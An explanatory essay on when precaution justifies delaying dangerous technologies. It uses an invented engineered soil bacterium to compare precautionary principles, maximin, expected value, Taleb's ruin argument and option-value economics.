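# Delaying dangerous technologies as a precaution against catastrophe

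## What does it mean to delay a technology as a precaution?

Precautionary delay means holding back the development or use of a technology because it might cause grave harm, before anyone has shown that the harm is likely. Scientists, governments and companies have tried it in biology, energy and farming, and people now debate whether to try it with advanced artificial intelligence. The hardest cases involve technologies that could cause an irreversible disaster. Some people think society should hold such technologies back until it understands the danger and can manage it, even if that takes decades. Others answer that such a long delay would itself harm people, or that it would not last.

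Suppose a company must decide whether to delay releasing a soil bacterium it has engineered to supply nitrogen to the roots of wheat and rice. Farmers could grow both crops with almost no bought fertiliser. Harvests would rise most where farmers are poorest, and fewer children there would go hungry. The company's ecologists expect the bacterium to stay near the crops, but they cannot rule out that it will spread into wild soils and crowd out microbes that most other plants depend on. Once it was released, nobody could remove it. When the directors ask for the odds, one ecologist says one in ten thousand, another says one in a hundred, and a third refuses to give a number because nobody has ever released anything like it.

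The directors could release the bacterium this spring, destroy the stock and give up, or wait. Waiting is appealing because it leaves both other choices available. Economists call the worth of keeping a choice open until one knows more "option value". The directors can end the wait whenever they like, but a later release cannot provide the food that hungry children need this year.

Such a wait is precautionary because it comes before there is proof of harm. The Umweltbundesamt's *Precautionary principle*, an explainer from Germany's environment agency, sets precaution beside two older duties, to repair damage that has happened and to prevent damage that people can foresee with reasonable probability. If the ecologists had watched the bacterium kill a meadow, stopping would have been ordinary prevention. Precaution begins earlier, when knowledge of the harm is still incomplete. The economists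 Gollier and Treich, whom the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* cites, define prevention as managing a risk and precaution as managing the wait for better scientific information. That definition fits delay unusually well, but it assumes that better information will come.

A precautionary principle is a rule about when people should delay a technology or take some other protective step, such as monitoring. The OECD mentions a count of at least 19 definitions. Under the weaker ones, a lack of scientific certainty about a serious harm does not excuse failing to guard against it, while the stronger ones forbid going ahead with the technology.

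### Forms and lengths of delay

The directors, or the government above them, could hold the bacterium back in several ways.

| Form | What it would mean for the bacterium | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | The company and its rivals agree among themselves to stop | Any of them changes its mind |
| Funding pause | The government stops paying for the research; laboratories with private money may carry on | The government resumes its grants |
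| Moratorium | A law, treaty or agreement stops all releases for the time being | A set date arrives, or a stated condition holds |
| Speed limit | Farmers may use the bacterium, but only on a fixed area that grows each year | Regulators raise or remove the cap |
| Approval before release | Nobody may release it until a regulator has judged the evidence | The regulator says yes |
| Permanent ban | The law forbids release, with no date and no condition | Only a repeal |

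A speed limit suits this technology badly because a living organism multiplies on its own once it is released. It makes more sense for power stations or factories, which people have to build one at a time. The OECD recommends a similar approach, with restrictions, strict monitoring and gradual introduction instead of a ban, for energy technologies that could help against climate change but might also do harm.

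The pauses, the moratorium and the speed limit are delays, while the permanent ban is a refusal. Approval before release can be either, depending on what the regulator demands. A company that must show that the bacterium stayed put through ten years of trials faces a delay, but a demand for proof that no harm will ever follow is in effect a refusal, because no experiment can establish that. A restriction counts as a delay if the people holding the technology back have named a condition that somebody could meet. The European Commission tried to build such a test into its 2000 guidance on the precautionary principle. As the OECD summarises it, precautionary measures stay in force only while the scientific data remain incomplete or inconclusive, and research has to continue in the meantime. The distinction can be less clear in practice, because governments can renew a moratorium until it amounts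 to a ban, and a later parliament can repeal a ban that was meant to be permanent.

A delay can also be short or long. A few weeks would let the ecologists repeat a worrying test. A year or two would allow trials in sealed greenhouses, and ten years would cover enough harvests to reveal slow changes in the soil. In thirty or fifty years, scientists might come to understand soil life much better, but a generation of farmers would have worked and died without the bacterium. Nearly everyone now alive would die before a delay of a century ended.

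In this dispute, a delay counts as long if some of the people who would have benefited die before it ends. Its length in months or years is only a rough guide. Six months is long for someone waiting for a drug against a fatal cancer, but ten years may not be long for a technology that makes life slightly more convenient. The distinction matters morally because a long delay permanently deprives some people of the benefit instead of only making them wait, usually for the sake of somebody else.

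### What kind of danger, and danger to whom

A catastrophe is a disaster that kills or ruins people on a vast scale. For example, the bacterium might wreck a whole continent's harvests for a decade, starving millions before the survivors recover. An existential catastrophe kills all of humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential, so unlike with other catastrophes, nobody can learn from it and do better next time. This would happen if the bacterium destroyed nearly all plant life, and people with it, or if a collapse left a few thousand survivors who could never rebuild.

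The ecologists' quarrel over odds depends on the distinction between risk and uncertainty. The law professor Christopher Stone (2001), in *Is There a Precautionary Principle?*, describes someone who plans a $200,000 house on a hillside where fires occasionally break out. Local records give an expected fire loss of $200 a year, and an owner who dislikes gambling might pay $250 a year to remove the danger. This is risk as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* defines it, because the owner knows the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each. She would face uncertainty if she knew the possible outcomes but had only vague odds or no meaningful ones, and ignorance if she could not even list the outcomes. New technologies usually involve uncertainty or ignorance. Stone's example is living modified organisms, which have no track record, or at best a roughly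 comparable one, so nobody can be sure of having thought of every outcome, let alone of its probability. The same is true of the invented bacterium, so the third ecologist is the one being careful.

The hillside house also illustrates a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a harm happens, given that it has not happened yet. If every fire destroys the house, Stone's figures imply a hazard rate of one in a thousand per year. The risk accumulates over time, so an owner who stays for thirty years has about a 3% chance of losing the house, and a family that stays for a hundred has about a 9.5% chance.

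Danger that builds up in this way, for as long as a vulnerable condition lasts, is a state risk. ("Risk" here just means danger, whether or not anyone knows the odds.) The threat of an asteroid strike is a state risk for humanity. A step risk, which some authors call a transition risk, comes from making a particular change, however long one waits before making it. Releasing the bacterium is a step, and if it is going to ruin wild soils, it will do so whether the company releases it this spring or in fifty years, unless somebody uses the time to learn how to make it safer. Meanwhile, a world without the bacterium may be more exposed to famine, a state risk that accumulates during the wait. Much of the argument over delay is about which kind of danger is larger.

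The last pair of terms concerns whose losses count. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose, count. On an impersonal view, the good lives of people whose existence depends on what we choose count as well. A child alive today who starves during the delay is a loss on both views, but if the bacterium ends human history, the billions of people who would have lived in later centuries are a loss only on the impersonal view. Two directors could therefore agree on every fact about the bacterium and still disagree about whether to wait fifty years.

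### Where the idea came from

The legal idea of precaution took shape in northern European pollution law. According to the OECD, Sweden's Environmental Protection Act of 1969 let authorities require protective measures or impose a ban without showing that harm would occur, as long as the risk was not too remote. West Germany named the idea *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from a word for foresight and care taken in advance. The ethicist Monika Bobbert (2025), in *Environmental damage, climate change and the precautionary principle from an ethical perspective*, finds a version of it in the federal government's first environmental programme, of 1971, which called for planning to prevent future damage. The Federal Immission Control Act, which covers air pollution, followed in 1974, although the OECD already sees the principle in a clean air act of 1970. According to the Umweltbundesamt, the government had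 declared precaution a guiding principle of its environmental policy by 1976.

*Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (O'Riordan and Cameron, 1994) traces the concept further back, to the heyday of German democratic socialism in the 1930s, and connects it with an ideal of good household management. That date is hard to believe, because Hitler took power in January 1933. Stone thinks such stories exaggerate the idea's originality, since the law encouraged people to take care in advance long before anyone coined the term.

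The German precautionary principle allowed the state to act early but did not require it to stop everything it didn't understand. According to the Umweltbundesamt, the state may step in when there are plausible or serious signs of a danger, and the burden of rebutting them then falls on the polluter. The response must be proportionate, and it can be as mild as a demand for more information.

The UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982) is much stricter. It passed by 111 votes to one, with the United States against and 18 states abstaining. Under it, states must avoid activities likely to do irreversible damage to nature. Activities likely to pose a significant risk must first be examined exhaustively, and their proponents must demonstrate that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. The most important clause for delay is that where possible adverse effects are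 "not fully understood, the activities should not proceed." Applied to the bacterium, that means no release, however hungry the farmers are. Stone objects that nobody ever fully understands the effects of anything, so the clause, taken literally, forbids all activity. (He quotes it with "shall"; the official text has the softer "should".) His objection is strong, because a delay that lasts until the effects are fully understood would never end, and the Charter's rule therefore amounts to a permanent refusal.

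Ten years later, the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) was much weaker. Under Principle 15, states should apply a precautionary approach "according to their capabilities". Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, they may not use the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against it. The drafters were worried about delays in protection, because governments had been citing gaps in the science as grounds for doing nothing about pollution. Principle 15 rules out that excuse but leaves open whether a government should hold back a new technology. A state could comply fully and still approve the bacterium immediately, provided that it also paid for any safeguards that were worth their cost. Stone finds the wording unhelpful, because hardly anyone wants to wait for full certainty; people disagree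 about how much to do, and at what price, given what they already know.

These texts are mainly about damage to the environment. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, extended the argument to human survival. In a 1999 talk, published as Joy (2000) in *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, he granted that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and machine intelligence could cure diseases and make goods far cheaper. But he was alarmed that small groups would be able to use them. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had often required large installations or rare expertise, which had helped governments control them, whereas the new technologies would be small and portable. The longer version, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", appeared in *Wired* in April 2000 and drew the conclusion that made Joy famous, that people should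 relinquish the technologies that are too dangerous.

Relinquishing is closer to refusing than to waiting, and critics immediately asked how much Joy wanted to give up. A reply in the computing journal Communications of the ACM accepted that giving up some technology "at the right level" was part of a responsible answer. It described renouncing all technology as neither desirable nor feasible, and renouncing a whole field such as nanotechnology as untenable. Delay falls between these positions because it asks people to give up a technology only for a time, but it also brings burdens that a flat refusal can avoid.

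### What an advocate of long delay has to show

Anyone who wants the company to sit on its bacterium for fifty years has three things to establish.

One assumption behind a precautionary delay is that waiting reduces the danger. Time alone doesn't reduce a step risk, which comes from taking a particular step, such as releasing a new organism. Someone has to use the delay to learn how to reduce the risk, and that knowledge may not be obtainable. Stone points out that a manufacturer can test a new building material before selling it, but for some hazards the data can't be obtained at any price. For example, a sealed greenhouse doesn't fully reproduce the conditions in wild soil, so the only complete test of a bacterium intended for release there is the release itself.

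A delay must also prevent greater losses than it causes. The losses it causes include the benefits people miss by going without the technology and any state risks the technology would have reduced. The OECD, for example, asks whether avoiding nuclear power is still the cautious choice now that the danger from climate change is much better understood. A full assessment would weigh such losses against a catastrophe of unknown probability, and the answer will depend partly on whether future people count.

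The delay also has to last. The reply in Communications of the ACM called giving up technological advance "economic suicide" for competing companies and nations, and competitors face the same pressure if they merely wait while others do not. A fifty-year moratorium on the bacterium would have to last through a dozen or so changes of government in every country with a laboratory able to make it, because a single release anywhere would end the moratorium for everybody.

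## When does uncertainty about a catastrophe justify waiting?

The directors cannot prove that their bacterium is dangerous or that it is safe. A rule that tells them to wait must therefore state what harm is feared and how bad it has to be, how much they must know about the link between the bacterium and that harm, and what they should do in response. In "Formulating the Precautionary Principle" (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson divided precautionary principles into these three parts, which are called the damage condition, the knowledge condition and the remedy. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that he found this structure in every version.

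Changing any one part makes the principle weaker or stronger.

| Part changed | Rule for the bacterium | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | If laboratory evidence suggests that it could ruin a region's soils, test it in sealed greenhouses before release | A moderate rule and a short delay |
| Damage condition | If laboratory evidence suggests that it could harm any wild plant, test it in sealed greenhouses before release | Stronger, because many more organisms qualify |
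| Knowledge condition | If it could conceivably ruin a region's soils, test it in sealed greenhouses before release | Stronger, because nobody can show that it could not |
| Remedy, made milder | If laboratory evidence suggests that it could ruin a region's soils, publish the evidence and keep studying it | Weaker, because the release can go ahead |
| Remedy, made harsher | If laboratory evidence suggests that it could ruin a region's soils, never release it | Stronger, because the delay becomes a refusal |

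Real declarations often leave these parts vague. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and environmentalists issued at a 1998 meeting in Wisconsin, covers any threat of harm to health or the environment and calls for "precautionary measures" without naming any. Turner and Hartzell point out that such measures could mean abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage or arranging to repair it afterwards. They also warn that the principle applies to everything if its knowledge condition requires too little evidence, but no longer covers the uncertain cases it was written for if the condition requires too much.

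### The objection that precaution forbids everything

Manson called one version of the precautionary principle the "catastrophe principle". It requires a remedy whenever the possible damage is catastrophic, however unlikely that damage may be. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. The standard reply is that God might instead punish people who believe out of caution and reward those who follow the evidence. Similarly, a precaution against one catastrophe might cause another.

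In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the best-known objection to strong precaution, which is that the principle gives no direction because it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. A restriction can do harm by depriving people of a benefit, as when slow approval keeps a useful drug from patients. It can also push people towards a substitute with its own dangers. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and strict limits on arsenic in tap water may lead people to dig private wells that contain more of it. The expense of regulation may also cause deaths by making people poorer. Sunstein cites disputed estimates that a $200 million regulation might, at worst, lead to about thirty deaths in this way.

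Suppose the directors adopt a rule forbidding any course that could possibly lead to catastrophe. They cannot release the bacterium, because it might ruin the soil of a continent. They cannot hold it back either, because a run of bad harvests might then cause a famine, which might start a war between nuclear powers. A small trial in an open field could let the bacterium escape, and destroying the stock carries the same danger of famine as holding it back. The rule forbids every option, so the directors cannot use it to decide whether to wait, let alone for how long.

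The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm reached a similar conclusion in 2002. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, count them among the critics who think uncertainty gives people as much reason to be bold as to be cautious. Harris and Holm also object to giving evidence of harm more weight than evidence of benefit. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they expect this to distort people's beliefs over time and eventually do more harm than good.

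Sunstein blames several habits of mind for making the precautionary principle seem to give guidance when it gives none. People dislike a loss much more than they like an equal gain, and many assume that nature is benign. A ruined meadow would be a loss of something that exists, but the food the bacterium would have grown is a gain nobody has had yet, so people easily leave it out of the comparison.

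Defenders of precaution have tried several quick replies to this objection, most of which the philosopher of science Daniel Steel rejects in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. One is to ignore any danger whose evidence falls below a fixed threshold, but the precaution's own dangers may pass that threshold too. The evidence that hunger kills children is much firmer than the evidence about the bacterium. Another reply is that avoiding harm matters more than doing good, so a regulator should worry more about permitting a harm than about preventing a benefit. Steel answers that regulating is itself an act, and any harm it does counts as harm. These answers are convincing. The objection defeats any principle that treats a bare possibility as decisive, but it does not rule out one that compares the evidence and the stakes on both sides.

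### Giving the worst outcome priority

The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed an early rule of this kind in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1984). He argued that people should give "greater heed" to a prophecy of doom than to a prophecy of bliss. He thought that without such a rule, the uncertainty of long-range forecasts could make concern for the future ineffectual. The rule favours a long delay, because the directors would have to wait as long as a credible forecast of ruined soils survived. Turner and Hartzell complain that Jonas never says how much greater the heed should be. The rule also fails when waiting is dangerous, because a forecast of famine is also a prophecy of doom, and the rule as Jonas states it does not rank one doom against another.

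A regulator can act as if a gloomy forecast were true without believing it, which answers the charge that precaution distorts belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a distinction between ordinary science, which aims at truth, and the science that regulators use, which aims at avoiding harm. Toxicologists, for example, usually divide the dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100 before they apply it to people.

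Decision theorists have a more exact rule called maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It can be far too cautious. Suppose one option yields 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while another yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first even if things are 99% certain to go well, giving up a possible 8 extra units to avoid a possible loss of 1.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, adapted from John Rawls: nobody has reliable odds, the decision-makers care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the feared outcomes are realistic. His everyday example is buying insurance.

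The bacterium may well meet all of these conditions except the one about gains, because hungry families care a great deal about the extra food. Gardiner's rule supports a long delay when people would give up little by waiting. If the company had instead engineered a glowing garden plant with the same ability to spread, the rule would justify holding it back, for fifty years if necessary. When waiting could itself end in catastrophe, the cautious option no longer guarantees an acceptable minimum, so the rule doesn't apply.

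Steel considers the cases covered by Gardiner's principle too easy for it to be useful, since almost any decision rule would recommend a precaution that has almost no drawbacks and is sure to prevent a catastrophe. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that the principle matches people's intuitions even about the standard environmental cases. Gardiner has a reply to Steel. On his account, the disagreement over climate change is about whether the principle's conditions hold, for instance about which outcomes are unacceptable, and a rule that directs people to that question is of some use. But the rule cannot settle the hard cases, which are mostly those in which delay has serious drawbacks.

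A rival rule, minimax regret, takes missed benefits into account. Under this rule, people compare each option's possible outcomes with the best they could have achieved, then choose the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows that this rule can conflict with maximin, though both look precautionary. In his example, adding iron acetate to a dying lake might save it but would poison some of the animals that drink there. Hansson gives the death of the lake a value of −12 and the harm to the animals −5. The worst outcome of treatment is −17, if the lake dies anyway, while the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, so the maximin choice is to do nothing. But if treatment would have worked, doing nothing leaves people 7 units worse off than they could have been, while needless treatment leaves them only 5 units worse off, so the minimax regret choice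 is to treat the lake.

In *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, Beyleveld and Brownsword defend a simpler comparison for cases of "extreme uncertainty", in which experts can say only that the probability of harm lies somewhere between zero and one. They argue that a regulator should prevent the harm if it would be worse than needlessly losing the technology's benefit. If the directors trusted none of their ecologists' odds, this rule would justify a delay for as long as they remained ignorant of the probability. But once they accept that the chance is nearer one in ten thousand than one in two, they know too much for the rule to apply. And if holding the bacterium back might also be catastrophic, they have to compare two disasters, and knowing which is worse is little help if one is much more likely.

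### Holding the precaution to its own standard

Steel's own principle starts from the requirement that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction when a threat is serious. He then lets people adjust Manson's three parts to the case, within two limits that he calls proportionality. The first is consistency, which means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. If no version can consistently recommend a pre-emptive war, for example, the principle cannot justify that war. The second is efficiency, which means preferring the precautions with smaller drawbacks among those that pass the consistency test.

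To apply this, the directors would choose a safety target and then look for the least demanding standard of evidence that still yields consistent advice. Suppose their target is that no continent permanently loses its soil life. Mere possibility is too weak a standard, because a famine might conceivably lead to a war that also ruins the soil, which would count against holding the bacterium back. If they require some scientific evidence, they can consistently hold it back, as long as they have evidence that the bacterium displaces other microbes and none that hunger destroys soils.

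The wait fails if the target is to avoid a large number of deaths, because many people would die during it. The directors could fix this by paying for fertiliser or food aid for as long as they withhold the bacterium. Efficiency also limits the length of the wait. If two years in sealed greenhouses would meet the target, a ten-year moratorium is excessive. Steel's principle therefore favours short delays and accepts a long one only if nothing less burdensome would meet the target. The principle is weak because it depends on an agreed target, and people who disagree about waiting will often disagree about the target too.

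Lauren Hartzell-Nichols, the Hartzell of the 2004 paper, later argued that people should give up looking for a single precautionary principle and write separate ones for particular kinds of threat. Hers covers only catastrophes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eight conditions in her principle, which define a catastrophe, the knowledge that triggers precaution and the measures that count as appropriate. Under an accompanying procedure, decision-makers estimate how likely the harms are in different scenarios, list every available precaution and its effectiveness, and name who is responsible for acting. The last step fills a gap in the Wingspread Statement, which she and Turner had criticised for not specifying who should bear the cost of caution.

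Her approach sets no standard length of delay. The directors would have to weigh a fifty-year moratorium against greenhouse trials, a version of the bacterium that cannot survive without a special nutrient, and anything else that might work. If waiting could cause a catastrophic famine, they would have to examine that threat by the same procedure. Steel objects that either all these separate principles have something in common, in which case a general principle exists after all, or their shared name is empty. That may be right, but the directors can use the procedure without a general theory.

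In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) repeats the charge of incoherence but defends an anti-catastrophe principle for the gravest risks. Under this principle, regulators may take special measures against a possible catastrophe even without reliable probabilities, provided that they count the costs of those measures and the new dangers they create. For lesser risks, his 2003 article suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

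On this approach, a bare worry about the bacterium is a reason to run experiments, while good evidence that it could wreck a continent's soils could justify a moratorium. The moratorium could be long if poor farmers had another source of nitrogen, but it would be hard to defend if they had none. According to Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, Sunstein accepted a role for the precautionary principle in 2021. So the dispute between him and moderate defenders of precaution is narrower than in 2003, and mostly about how much weight to give the worst case.

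### How small chances of ruin add up

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue for much stricter precaution, but only against one kind of danger. They distinguish between local harm, which a society can recover and learn from, and ruin, which spreads through the whole system and can never be undone. Where the possible harm is local, they accept weighing it against the benefits, as they do for small amounts of nuclear power, because even a bad accident stays in one region. They think nobody should take an action suspected of risking global ruin unless it is nearly certain to be safe.

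Their main argument is that a society that accepts one risk of ruin because it is small will have the same reason to accept the next small risk. If each risk has probability *p* and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of ruin is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a risk of one in ten thousand, the figures are as follows.

| Number of risks taken | Chance of ruin |
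|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

The arithmetic is correct, and it is a good reason not to judge each new technology in isolation. But ruin becomes certain only if the risks keep coming and do not shrink fast enough. If the first release carried a one in ten thousand risk of ruin and each later release were half as dangerous as the one before, the total risk would stay below one in five thousand, even over an endless series. A delay could therefore be very valuable if people used it to learn how to make later releases safer.

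The same calculation can count against waiting. If a world without the bacterium faced a one in ten thousand chance each year of a famine that ends civilisation, and the bacterium would remove this danger, waiting fifty years would carry a risk of about 0.5%. That is about fifty times the ecologists' lowest estimate of the risk from a single release. Taleb and colleagues treat natural dangers as practically negligible because life has survived them for about three billion years. But that record is much less reassuring about a civilisation that depends on a few staple crops than about life on Earth.

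Their second argument is that ruin is permanent, so its harm is infinite, and any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. The incoherence objection applies here too, in mathematical form. If release and delay both carry some chance of ruin, both have infinite expected harm and the directors cannot rank them. Even cutting the chance from one in a hundred to one in a million would appear to achieve nothing, since infinite harm multiplied by either number is still infinite.

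The paper's advice on genetically modified crops comes close to a permanent refusal. Such plants can spread and interbreed, and tests cannot reproduce all the conditions in the wild, so only a very long record without harm would count as evidence of safety. The invented bacterium fits this description exactly. Taleb and colleagues reject the threat of famine as a reason to go ahead, comparing that argument to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They blame hunger on bad policy and note that the United States converts more than 40% of its maize into ethanol. That is a fair reply if governments will feed people another way while they wait, but otherwise the precaution harms the hungry.

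The Parrott Lab, a crop-genetics group at the University of Georgia, objects that the paper by Taleb and colleagues ignores biological constraints and never checks its formulas against biology. Taleb and colleagues had anticipated this objection and answered that nobody consults a carpenter about the odds at roulette. The comparison is weak because the odds at roulette can be calculated from the wheel's design, but only biological evidence can show whether a crop's chance of causing ruin is one in ten thousand or practically zero.

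The philosopher Rupert Read, one of the co-authors, argues in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* that ignorance strengthens the case for caution, because the less people know, the more room there is for a devastating worst case. He answers the objection that caution leads to paralysis by saying that it has to be judged "in the round". For example, someone who stays at home forever to avoid traffic will suffer from lack of exercise. This is sensible, but it means giving up the claim that one danger can override everything else. If the directors must judge what is safest on balance, they have to compare the danger of release with the danger of delay.

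### What expected value recommends

The usual method for such comparisons is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose the bacterium would save 200,000 lives a year, so two million people it could have saved would die during a ten-year wait, and suppose the feared catastrophe would kill 500 million. Two million is 0.4% of 500 million, so waiting reduces expected deaths only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.4 percentage points.

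An ecologist who puts that chance at one in ten thousand should oppose the wait, since even removing the whole danger would save too few lives. At one in a hundred, the wait is worthwhile if it removes more than two fifths of the danger. If the directors give those two estimates equal weight, the wait has to remove about four fifths. These answers depend not only on how bad the worst case is but also on how much safer the wait would make the release, which maximin leaves out, and how much good the technology would do in the meantime. If waiting also raised the chance of a war, the directors would count the expected deaths from the war against waiting. Expected value can support a long delay, a short one or none, and it still gives an answer when every option is dangerous.

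A drawback of the method is that it needs probabilities, and one of the three ecologists refused to supply any. Tomasik, a writer on the ethics of suffering, replies in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* that a rough estimate is less arbitrary than assuming the worst. If early studies suggest a 90% chance that one pesticide causes cancer and a 40% chance that another does, it makes little sense to treat both as certain to cause it. He also thinks that expected-value reasoning supports going slowly with a radically new technology such as molecular nanotechnology. If it works, people can enjoy it for billions of years, so there is no hurry, whereas a mistake might do permanent damage. This argument is strongest for people who care mainly about the far future, and much weaker for anyone who will die before the technology arrives.

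Many people also want to do more to avoid a disaster than expected value would justify. In Sunstein's example, most people would choose to lose $20 for certain over a 1% chance of losing $1,980, even though the gamble loses only $19.80 on average. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when people know the exact odds, and argues that this supports precaution better than a dislike of unknown odds does. This doesn't require maximin, which considers only the worst outcome of each option. If the directors counted each death in the catastrophe twice, a ten-year wait would have to lower the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, instead of 0.4, to be worthwhile.

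Expected value also does not account for who agreed to the risk. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar base precaution on the claim that it is wrong to expose people to grave danger without their consent. Someone may choose to play Russian roulette, but may not point the gun at another person, however good the odds. But the farmers who go without the bacterium have not consented to the delay either, so consent alone does not favour waiting.

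The most serious difficulty for expected value is tiny probabilities of enormous harm. Suppose that the directors take the impersonal view, that the catastrophe would be existential, and that ten trillion people would otherwise live in the future. Waiting would then be justified, even if it caused two million deaths, as long as it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in five million. Nobody can measure a difference that small. One person's hunch could justify ten years of hunger, and someone else's hunch that famine might lead to extinction could cancel it. The comparison would then rest on two invented numbers, the same problem as in Pascal's wager.

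One remedy, ignoring any probability below a cut-off, has two weaknesses. Thousands of risks that are each negligible can together make ruin likely, as the table above shows, and a company could avoid the cut-off by splitting a large risk into small steps.

A better test is to ask what kind of evidence supports each number. Beyleveld and Brownsword cite a German study of herbicide-resistant crops that sorts risks into three classes: those supported by both theory and data, those that follow from accepted theory but lack data, and speculative ones with neither. The fear that the bacterium will crowd out soil microbes probably belongs in the second class, because competition between microbes is well understood but nobody has observed this bacterium competing in the wild. The chain from a delayed release through famine to nuclear war and extinction is much more speculative. Giving that chain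 little weight lets the directors act on the danger they can explain, though they must still count the deaths that hunger alone would cause.

The test works less well for a technology so new that no accepted theory describes how it might fail. A real danger could then look like speculation until somebody works out the theory. On Sunstein's scale, such a possibility would justify immediate research, but a delay of decades would need stronger evidence than an inability to rule the danger out.

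## What can be learned by waiting, and what should end the wait?

The economic case for keeping a choice open goes back to two papers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that might be developed. Development can't be undone, but preserved land can still be developed later. If people may learn in the meantime how much the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an extra value because they can still act on what they learn. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a proposed ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

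This extra value is called quasi-option value. In its account of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD defines it as the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and delay offers a chance to learn. Of these conditions, advocates of delay most often take the chance to learn for granted.

Suppose, for illustration, that a technology has a 0.9 probability of being safe and a 0.1 probability of being disastrous. Launching it is worth 100 if it is safe and −600 if it is disastrous, and nobody can undo a launch. Launching now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30 on average. Waiting reduces the benefit of a safe launch by a fifth, to 80. If waiting is certain to reveal whether the technology is safe, the owners will launch only if it is, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 on average.

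Suppose the wait reveals the truth only with probability *q*. If it reveals nothing, launching afterwards is worth 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 600 = 12, which is still better than giving up. Waiting is therefore worth 72*q* + 12(1 − *q*) = 12 + 60*q*, which beats launching now only if *q* is above 0.3.

Waiting helps only if it reveals the danger, because the owners would launch anyway if they heard nothing, and proof of safety would not change that. The threshold also depends on how much is lost by waiting. If the loss equalled a third of the benefit, *q* would have to exceed 0.5. If it exceeded two thirds, waiting would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to reveal the truth.

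*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) distinguishes two quantities that people call "option value". Quasi-option value is the value of learning to someone who will wait anyway, which is 60*q* in the example. Investors usually mean the net value of waiting, which subtracts the loss from delay and is 60*q* − 18. If *q* is 0.2, the value of learning is 12 but the net value of waiting is −6, so an advocate who cites only the 12 leaves out the loss from delay.

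### Does the prospect of better science call for more caution now?

The owners in the example face an all-or-nothing choice. But many dangers build up with use, as when a pollutant collects in the soil, and people have to decide how much to use while scientists study the harm. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) compared two societies that consume such a substance over two periods. Both face the same odds of harm, but one expects its scientists to learn more before the second period. They asked whether that society should consume less than the other in the first period.

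Expecting good information later gives a society reasons both to carry on now and to hold back. It can cut back later if the news is bad, so it loses less by carrying on for now. Gollier and colleagues call this strategy "learn then act". But a society that will respond strongly to the news also faces a more variable future, and people often prepare for a variable future by holding back today, a strategy called "act then learn".

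The balance depends on people's risk aversion, which is how much they dislike a gamble, and their prudence, which is how strongly they want to save when their future becomes riskier. If *v* is the value people get from consumption, absolute risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′ and absolute prudence is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″. Gollier and colleagues showed that the prospect of better information justifies lower consumption today only if *P* is greater than 2*A*.

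This condition is demanding. With the most common formula for *v*, it requires relative risk aversion, a standard measure, to be below 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates from 0.1 to 100, and say that explaining the high returns on shares would require a value of about 30. When the value is exactly 1, better information makes no difference to consumption today unless the harm is also irreversible.

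Irreversibility usually strengthens the case for caution, but not always. In a numerical example with relative risk aversion of one half, better information cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4. When nobody could remove the substance faster than it decayed naturally, consumption fell below 2. With relative risk aversion of 2, the two effects worked against each other, and more information sometimes raised consumption. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later paper, concludes that irreversibility favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

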